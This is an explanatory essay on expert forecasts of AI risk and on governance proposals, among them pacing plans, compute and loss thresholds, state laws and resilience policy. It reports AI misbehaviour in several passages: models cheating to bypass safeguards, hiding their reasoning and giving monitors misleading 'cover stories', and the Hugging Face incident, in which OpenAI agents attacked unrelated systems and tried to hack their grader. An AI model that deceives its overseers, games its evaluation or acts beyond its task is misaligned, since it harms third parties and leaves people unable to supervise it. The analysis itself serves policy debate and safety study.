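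When Slattery (2026) summarised Saeri and colleagues' results in a forum post, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. If not, AI may have become associated with dangers that already existed. A bank collapse in 2029 will probably involve AI, just as it would involve computers, but that wouldn't mean AI had made it more likely. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely the same harms would be without AI, so their results don't answer his question.

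An earlier forecasting tournament produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. There, though, a catastrophe meant around 800 million deaths. The definition probably explains much of the gap, but specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. (Superforecasters are people with the best records at predicting world events.)

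### Where the panel split

The experts mostly agreed that users and the public are the most exposed to AI's risks, and that developers and governments are the most responsible for reducing them. They disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes are, and an average can hide this disagreement. If 80 experts put a risk at 5% and 20 put it at 65%, the average is 17%, even though no expert gave that estimate.

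In their comments, panellists disagreed widely about AI pursuing its own goals. Some said that AI has no goals, and that any harm comes from values people have put into it. One expected that by 2030 models could reliably finish work that takes an engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would be enough for a model nobody had realised was misaligned to carry out a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow agents, each going slightly wrong and doing limited damage.

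One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency. One expert who rated it gave catastrophe a 10% chance, or 5% with cost-effective measures, and cited gradual disempowerment as a reason for not going lower. The expert thought users were primarily responsible, because they choose what to delegate. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably disagree, since they argue that competition leaves people little choice.

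These experts answered when GPT-5 was only a few months old, so their estimates predate today's much stronger models. They were also specialists in AI risk. Of 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, and the rest of the panel volunteered or came through professional networks. People who think the risks are overblown are less likely to spend three rounds rating them. Only nine panellists said they worked at a frontier AI company, so the study is little guide to opinion inside those companies. Peter Slattery, one of its authors, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the team was saying only that experts thought these risks deserved attention, not that they would definitely happen.

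### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of what AI would be able to do by now are much easier to judge. In 2025 Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most forecasters expected less. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

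AI researchers made the largest forecasting error. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Company leaders came closest, and Todd found that what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, reports a worse record, with only one hit among five well-known predictions that it considers settled, but it counts predictions that come true late as misses. Its misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, a level that many software teams have since more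 or less reached. Five predictions are also too few to establish anyone's accuracy.

Todd's results are weaker evidence about the future than the number of misses suggests. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and other forecasters may have done the same. If so, many of the misses came from a single mistake, and forecasters who have corrected it won't necessarily keep guessing too low.

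Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. According to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026), an article for the conservative site Townhall, he has since conceded that he was wrong about jobs. AI has made radiologists more productive without eliminating them, much as it has with software engineers. Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs runs until 2030, so it is too early to judge.

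So forecasts of capability have been too low, but this doesn't show that forecasts of harm were too low as well. A forecast of harm has at least two parts:

chance of harm = chance that AI reaches a given level × chance of harm if it does

Suppose that in 2025 one sceptic gave AI a 30% chance of reaching some level of capability by 2028, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, for an overall estimate of 3%. If AI has now reached that level, her estimate should rise to 10%. Another sceptic already thought AI was 90% likely to reach that level, but put the chance of catastrophe if it did at only 1%. His estimate should rise from 0.9% to 1%. Todd's scoring should therefore worry people who felt safe because they expected slow progress, who may include some of the superforecasters. It matters less to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument depends mainly on how people deploy AI.

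Enthusiasts can't take much comfort from it either. If rapid progress automatically gave people more control over their lives, economic output should show some of that by now, but it doesn't yet, even though AI has scored 94% on FrontierMath.

### People who work on the models

Some of the strongest warnings come from people who build AI or study its safety. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger gave this estimate shortly after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

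More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

They reason that models trained by trial and reward get better at cheating as they become more capable, and may bypass safeguards if that raises their score. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this. But according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models write down less of their reasoning, and some have produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If this is right, greater capability is weakening one of the main methods of supervision, as one would expect on the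 threshold view.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Warnings from employees of AI companies are more credible because employees have seen models that outsiders can't test, and those who criticise their employers risk their jobs and perhaps the value of their shares. A chief executive's warning that a product could be dangerously powerful is harder to interpret, because the executive is also telling investors how capable the product is.

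Employees are a selected group too. People who think the danger is imaginary are unlikely to take jobs in alignment, and those who think it is overwhelming may resign, as Coxon did. Mills's sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show what share of the staff agrees with them. But more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, so the worry evidently extends beyond a handful of people.

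Insiders also know more about some parts of the question than others. Hubinger is well placed to judge whether a model deceives its supervisors, but his 10% estimate of extinction also depends on how armies, banks or power companies would respond to one that did, and he has no special knowledge of that. His estimate therefore deserves less weight than his observations of models.

### Experts who expect people to stay in charge

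Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep most of the power that AI creates, and Weston and Foerster think researchers can build AI that improves people's abilities along with its own. They too have something at stake, if only their reputations, and Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their thesis into a book. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that it is hard to find middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario. This favours *AI 2027* on speed, but Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with it mainly about what happens once capable AI exists.

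Franzen, a journalist rather than an AI researcher, is optimistic for other reasons. He believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have other powerful AIs on their side. The first argument depends on intelligence bringing good values with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disputes this with his "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The second argument is better, but it depends on the other AIs not sharing the same faults, and Amodei fears they might. Franzen is more afraid of people using AI to hurt one another.

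In January 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University collected more than 200 essays on how people could stay resilient as AI changes their lives. The organisers asked which abilities people should cultivate and what they should do now. One of the less hopeful contributors, Stiennon (2026), formerly on OpenAI's technical staff, expects AI to outperform any human at most economically and strategically important tasks within about ten years. People might then lose control suddenly, in an AI revolt, or so gradually that they don't notice. Stiennon thinks human survival probably depends on countries agreeing to restrict AI that can outthink people until researchers know how to align it.

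Stiennon's view of today's AI, however, resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's. Stiennon argues that if developers stopped improving their models now, existing AI would change the world over several years, as smartphones and the internet did. They disagree about whether much stronger AI would be different in kind, which is hard to settle from experience with current models.

### Why some forecasts can't be scored

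Todd could score his FrontierMath forecast because the benchmark has a published result. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction is much harder to check. Nobody would be alive to check it if that happened, and if it doesn't happen, that won't show he was wrong, because he considered that outcome more likely.

Extinction forecasts are hard to check because, unlike rain forecasts, they can't be tested over a series of trials. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another at 1%. If ten years pass safely, the evidence favours the second person by a factor of only 1.1, because they gave that outcome a 99% chance and the first gave it 90%. If the two had instead given those chances for rain each day, and 100 days passed without rain, the evidence would favour the second by a factor of nearly 14,000 (1.1 to the power of 100), assuming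 the days were independent.

A good record of forecasting AI benchmarks is only weak evidence that someone can forecast human extinction, because it shows skill at extending a trend, and extinction has no past trend to extend. Also, if a warning assumes that governments won't act and it then leads them to act, nobody will ever learn whether it was right.

Forecasts are easier to check when forecasters also predict earlier events that their theory makes likely. The Delphi panel's estimates for 2030 allow a partial check of this kind. Assuming no new measures, the panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and the other six at least 5%, so it expected at least two of the 24 risks, on average, to reach the catastrophic level. If none has by then, that will be only some evidence that the panel was too pessimistic, because the risks are linked and could easily all fail to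 materialise together. The panel could also turn out to be right only by its own definition, which would count $100 billion of AI-assisted fraud as a catastrophe, though few people would.

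## Proposals that limit or slow the most capable AI

People who hold the threshold view want to act before AI reaches the dangerous level because they doubt that anyone could correct a mistake afterwards. Their proposals range from a ban on one kind of system to a voluntary promise of audits. Such a rule needs a trigger, a fact that companies or officials can use to tell when it applies, and nobody has yet found one that reliably tracks what a model can do.

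### A ban on one combination of abilities

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes barring any AI that combines high autonomy, generality and superhuman ability, because he thinks people couldn't control it. Companies could build nearly everything else, including an assistant that writes letters for a housing office. The least troubling systems have only one of the three properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions by itself, or AlphaGo, which excelled only at the board game Go. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and their makers would have to work hard to manage them. One example is an "oracle" that is clever and general but only answers questions.

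Aguirre wants any permitted system that acts by itself to come with a number for its chance of failure and a reason to believe that number. Engineers already supply such figures in other safety-critical work. The best reason to believe the number would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. In 2025 such proofs were practical only for short programs and simple properties, and he hoped AI would help extend them. AI's progress in mathematics since then makes this more plausible, but someone would still have to define "people stay in control" precisely before trying to prove it.

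Autonomy and generality are hard to measure, so Aguirre uses computing power as a stand-in. He proposes legal caps of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one. The second cap limits speed because he thinks people can't direct a system that works far faster than they do. National governments would enforce the caps, ideally under an agreement that included the United States and China. He wants a public programme to build security features into chips to help officials control large-scale computing. He would also restrict the public release of powerful models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

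He accepts that waiting would delay cures for many diseases. But he argues that people can still have the benefits of superhuman AI later if they wait, whereas they may not be able to undo the harm if they rush. This is true for humanity as a whole, but people who die in the meantime would miss those benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, gives those people more weight.

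The proposal has also become harder to adopt since Aguirre published it in March 2025. Autonomy lagged at the time, and he thought people could probably manage tool AI as long as it stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the day. GPT-6.2 Astra has since spent about 15 hours breaking into a hardened network by itself. It may not match the best people on all three properties, since it fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. But a ban that once covered only systems that didn't exist might now mean withdrawing products, or setting the limit just above what companies already sell.

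### A request for brakes

The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks for much less. Its 1,386 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, want the American government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They include Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter does not prohibit anything or specify what would trigger a slowdown. The signatories want to be able to slow down later, because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that the idea works only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

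By September, Amodei wanted an actual slowdown. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

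People called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models go wrong in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment.

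His plan has three steps, which needn't come in order. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some such agreements would be legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments seek terms with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides' compliance can be checked. Training and technical progress would continue throughout, but more slowly.

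### Five principles and a waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Amodei published on 30 November, turns this into an outline for legislation with five principles. The table covers the first four.

| Principle | When it applies | What companies must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company starts training a new frontier model, or starts using one internally | Assess alignment, monitoring and security risks; disclose serious incidents | The company itself, at first |
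| Testing and auditing | A company has a frontier model | Submit it to rigorous tests | Government agencies or testers they license |
| Embedded evaluators | A company works at the frontier | Give evaluators roughly the access employees have | The evaluators |
| Speed limit | A company has a significantly more capable model | Wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models | A qualified agency, which could lengthen the wait |

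The fifth principle is pacing the frontier. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. The government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or selling it, but would have to follow a set procedure so that officials couldn't decide arbitrarily or in secret. Including internal use matters because companies' strongest models are often unreleased.

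Amodei's speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people. He points out that AI companies have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips work more efficiently, so a ban on all self-improvement would forbid a lot of harmless work. The speed limit would allow that work but require a waiting period, so that people have a couple of months to examine a new model before it helps make the next one.

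How much time this buys depends on how useful the new model is. During the wait, researchers can go on using the previous model, so they lose only what the new one would have added. If the new model would let them work s times as fast,

delay = length of wait × (1 − 1/s)

With a 75-day wait, the company loses 25 days if the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, and 50 days if it would make research three times as fast. The delays add up over successive models, but no single wait can delay research by more than its own length. So the rule slows a company most when each new model greatly speeds up research, which is when Amodei most wants a slowdown.

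Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, which will apply to each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). By the same formula, a 14-day wait for a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast sets research back by less than five days. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

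The proposed rule has at least two gaps. It applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by improving its models in many steps that are each too small to be significant. The rule also restricts how people use a new model but doesn't delay its sale. If a company sold the model during the waiting period, its rivals could use it in their own research, and an agency would have to monitor the customers as well as the developer.

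### Too little, or too much?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, supports the main parts of the plan but considers it far too weak. Eli Lifland (2026) gives the group's estimates in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A 60 to 90 day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement of one training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

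These are middle values from a model with wide uncertainty. But if they are roughly right, the waiting period alone won't provide the year or two of delay that Amodei wants. The rest of the delay would have to come from the government's power to block models, and Lifland thinks disputes over that are unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so poor. He would still rather give the government that power than let companies judge their own risks.

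Lifland's group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes companies can build AI safely. The two disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take. If it takes only a year or two, the United States might be able to finish it before losing its lead. Lifland thinks it will take many years, much longer than the lead would last, so a slowdown in one country can't be enough.

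In the meantime, the group proposes limiting the share of computing that companies use to make AI more capable (Larsen and Dean, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing, and an independent auditor would check. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing to make AI more capable. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The company could use the remaining computing for customers and safety research.

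A limit on capabilities work would give companies a reason to relabel it as safety work, and the two can overlap, since a training run that makes a model more honest may also make it more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the simplest defence would be to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Nothing would then count as safety work, so they propose a narrower definition that still counts doubtful cases as capabilities work. An auditor can at least see where the chips are and what they are running, which is easier than judging whether a model is safe.

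Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind Amodei's plan. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices can succeed commercially and rivals copy them. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a leading company also draws its rivals into the race to build superintelligence, and that what Anthropic regards as the top is still "woefully inadequate". He thinks today's safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that careful management will be enough for much stronger ones. As he says, Amodei mostly asserts that it will be enough without arguing for it.

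David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Anthropic can afford licensed testers and embedded evaluators, and Amodei published the plan less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading.

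Other parts of the plan don't fit the accusation. The waiting period would affect the leading companies, because a company well behind the frontier has no such model to hold back. Amodei also wants states to be free to exceed the federal law, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Sacks's charge is a better argument for exempting small developers than for having no rules, and the state laws already largely exempt them.

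### The state laws

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws aimed at frontier developers. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois law is similar. The table is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

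| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028 |

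In California and New York, the state's attorney general can sue offenders, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. That is a small sum for a company with revenue in the tens of billions, although the damage to its reputation might hurt it more.

These laws are much milder than Amodei's plan. They mostly require companies to write down how they will handle serious risks and to report what goes wrong, and developers don't need permission before a training run. Unlike his plan, they have already been enacted, and officials could use the reports to decide whether stricter rules are necessary. The heaviest duties apply only to companies above a certain revenue, which spares small firms but would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that trained a very powerful model and sold nothing.

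### A promise made at the White House

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and calls for four layers of control:

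- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves room for turning the measures into law later.

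The New York Times reported the same day, as Basu notes, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns that people inside the company raised months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. The first two layers can't stop leaders from dismissing such concerns. The outside auditor and the board committee might, if they learn of the concerns and the directors are willing to overrule the chief executive. But no official can punish a company that ignores its auditor or never appoints one.

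### Strong models below the legal line

The California and New York laws use a compute threshold on the assumption that the most capable models take the most computing to train. On 4 December Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Both states' definitions of a frontier model start at 10^26 operations, so these models fall outside them.

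Anthropic may still be covered, because a developer needs only one model above the line. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" means the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, could have used more. But the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining, so Anthropic did not get below the line by counting only part of the training.

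*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish saying that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident, which helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, outside the rules. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's bill, and since June it has recommended 10^25, the figure the European Union's AI Act already uses. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than most rivals', because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. This also counts against the charge of regulatory capture, though companies keep their training figures secret and outsiders can't check the comparison.

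A lower threshold helps only for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that developers' methods become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about 15 months, and the new threshold will have the same problem as the old one. Lawmakers could keep lowering it, but each reduction would also cover more developers whose models are far behind the frontier.

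The same figure weakens the case for Aguirre's cap of 10^27, which is more than ten times the computing that most of this year's Claude models used. Nesov guesses that the model Anthropic has postponed until January will need about 1.5 × 10^27, so the cap may soon block a model. But by then, smaller models may be able to do much of what Aguirre fears.

backslashN's own worry is about international agreements, many of which depend on inspectors finding every large cluster of chips. About 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40% of their top speed, can perform 10^26 operations in around four months. If a tenth of the computing were enough, so would be 2,500 chips, which are much easier to hide. Nesov replies that it depends on how much the most dangerous abilities require, and that may still be more than 10^26. Nobody outside the companies knows, and even there people may find out only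 after training the model.

### Limiting what models learn from text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. No developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had improved by a definite amount. These limits should stay useful longer than a compute threshold, since gains from more efficient methods still appear as lower loss.

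But pretraining is only the first stage. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 also had about the same loss, yet scored 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and reward. A limit on loss would push companies to do more of this training, which Amodei and others suspect of teaching models to cheat. Kaplan therefore considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself.

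Developers could also manipulate the loss. Loss is often expressed as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. A model that always gives the correct next word a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2. If its developer trains it to give the correct word a one-in-a-million chance one time in twenty, its perplexity rises to about 3.9, although it has lost no knowledge. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z, whose perplexity would be infinite. They think auditors would catch this trick but might struggle to agree on subtler cases.

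They also warn of an "overhang", a stock of unused discoveries that builds up if a limit stops companies from training better models but not from discovering better methods. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Most ways of slowing AI have this problem, including the waiting period, during which a more capable model is ready to use. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit because they think a delay now is worthwhile, even if some of the delayed progress happens faster later.

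Anthropic would prefer to combine several measurements: what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models is done by AI. A combination is harder to game than a single number, but someone has to decide how to combine the measurements, and a company that dislikes the result can dispute each one.

### Regulating the loop directly

Narayanan would regulate full recursive self-improvement (RSI) rather than set rules that apply when AI reaches a certain level of capability or computing, becomes superintelligent, or causes a certain amount of harm. Amodei also fears RSI, and OpenAI has written that whether to proceed with it must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". The company added that RSI, if done carelessly, could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understand. So a leading proponent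 of the use-dependent view and two of the companies competing to build stronger AI agree on what to regulate, which is rare in this debate.

They agree less on what the rule would be. Amodei's waiting period slows the loop but doesn't require anyone to do anything during the wait. A company whose AI did all the research could comply by letting 60 days pass between models, and the loop would still be closed. Narayanan wants people involved at enough points in the process to oversee it, and speed alone wouldn't determine whether a laboratory met that condition. Before a company uses a new model in its research, a combined rule might require named researchers to explain what changed in the model and why they expect it to stay under control.

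Such a rule would also need a trigger. A company could satisfy a crude version by having an employee press "approve" on plans that nobody had read, a habit Narayanan and Kapoor warn about in ordinary workplaces. Anthropic has proposed publishing three things that would help: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Regulators could use the first to judge how close AI research is to running without people, and the second to judge whether the people still involved are contributing anything useful. But a company that counts AI as "leading" a project only when no person works on it will report a lower share than one with a looser definition, so regulators would have to set the definitions.

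They would also need access to information inside the companies. Anthropic defended its redactions to METR's assessment by saying that the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since a public account of how to automate AI research would speed up the process that the rule is meant to restrain. Bank supervisors handle a similar conflict by reading confidential records, and a regulator with the same legal right could examine the evidence without publishing it. None of the three state laws grants that right, and the accord lets the companies decide whether to give such access.

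## Proposals that govern use, design and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society to cope with AI's failures than limit how capable AI becomes. If harm comes mainly from how people deploy AI, governments can act on the hospitals, banks and software suppliers that use it, whatever the size of the model. People who fear gradual disempowerment also look to institutions, but they want more than protection against failures because they think people can lose control while everything appears to work.

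### Policy without reliable odds

A government can often judge a safety rule by multiplying the probability of an accident by the harm it would cause. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this is impossible for AI catastrophes. A car insurer has records of past accidents and a poker player knows what is in the deck, but people who estimate AI risk have no comparable record or model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the beliefs behind them turn out to be wrong. They also object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of a danger that reasonable people doubt.

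They first recommend reducing the uncertainty. Researchers know very little about how criminals use AI, partly because the main database of AI incidents relies on news reports and so reflects what journalists chose to cover. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on real use and require reports of failures, and they suggest joint studies by researchers who disagree. They seem to have in mind evidence like the NCSC's account of this autumn's attacks.

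Their second recommendation is resilience, the capacity to deal with harm. This includes limiting the damage after an incident and preventing a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, from causing harm at all. A housing office with offline copies of its files and a clerk who can still write a refusal unaided is better prepared for a cyberattack, a faulty update or the supplier's bankruptcy, without the council having to guess which will happen.

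Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups, and say openly that the last could backfire.

| Group | Examples | If AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Preparing for defence | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Still useful |
| Direct defences | Early warning, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
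| Spreading AI and its regulation widely | Competition, downloadable models, several regulators instead of one | Might make it harder to control |

### The case against keeping AI in a few hands

Non-proliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls on chips or a ban on downloadable models. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments couldn't enforce such limits for long, because many organisations already know how to build capable models. As the cost of building them keeps falling, officials would have to monitor more and more computers.

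They also think the limits would make society more fragile. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows and had the same flaws. If most banks and hospitals relied on the same two or three AI models, a single flaw could expose all of them. And if a country's safety depended on nobody stealing a model, one theft would defeat the policy. Restriction would also mean that only employees of a few companies could do safety research that needs deep access to the models.

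Customers briefly experienced this dependence in June. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after Fable 5's public release. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 didn't return worldwide until 1 July. An office that had built its work around Fable 5 would have needed another model, or staff who could manage without one. But the government could intervene so quickly only because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled.

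The argument is weaker for weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor say that existing defences against bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, will also work against attackers who use AI. These defences probably will work against any single attempt. But a defence that stops 99% of attempts lets through about one attack if there are a hundred attempts and ten if there are a thousand, so the danger depends heavily on whether AI increases the number of people able to try. In computer security, Narayanan and Kapoor expect better tools for finding flaws to favour defenders, though the NCSC's Dave Chismon is less hopeful.

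### Harm that outruns repair

Resilience requires time to respond and something left to repair. Suppose an intrusion starts on one machine and the number of compromised machines doubles every hour. Defenders who need eight hours to stop it will lose 256 machines, while those who need four will lose only 16. But if the next model's intrusions double every half hour, the faster defenders will also lose 256. Preparation helps, but it has to keep improving at about the same pace as the attacks.

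The Hugging Face incident is moderately encouraging because Hugging Face's defences worked sooner than OpenAI's supervision of its own agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, what was missing for economic, social and informational harms was mostly legal or institutional authority, which a government can supply. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly the technical means.

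Some harm can't be repaired. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies a government may consider, and that leaders should make trade-offs in favour of their own citizens only within that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody knows which strategies carry such a risk, and that a restriction might itself carry one. But they prefer policies that do little harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong, and they should apply the same test to their own assumption that there will be time to adapt. If that assumption is wrong, a government that relied on resilience alone might have no chance to correct its mistake.

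### Europe's two sets of rules

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mainly regulates AI according to how it is used. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and classes others as "high-risk", including many in hiring, education and public benefits. If the housing office were in the EU, an assistant that judged who qualified for hardship relief would probably be high-risk, even if its software were simple.

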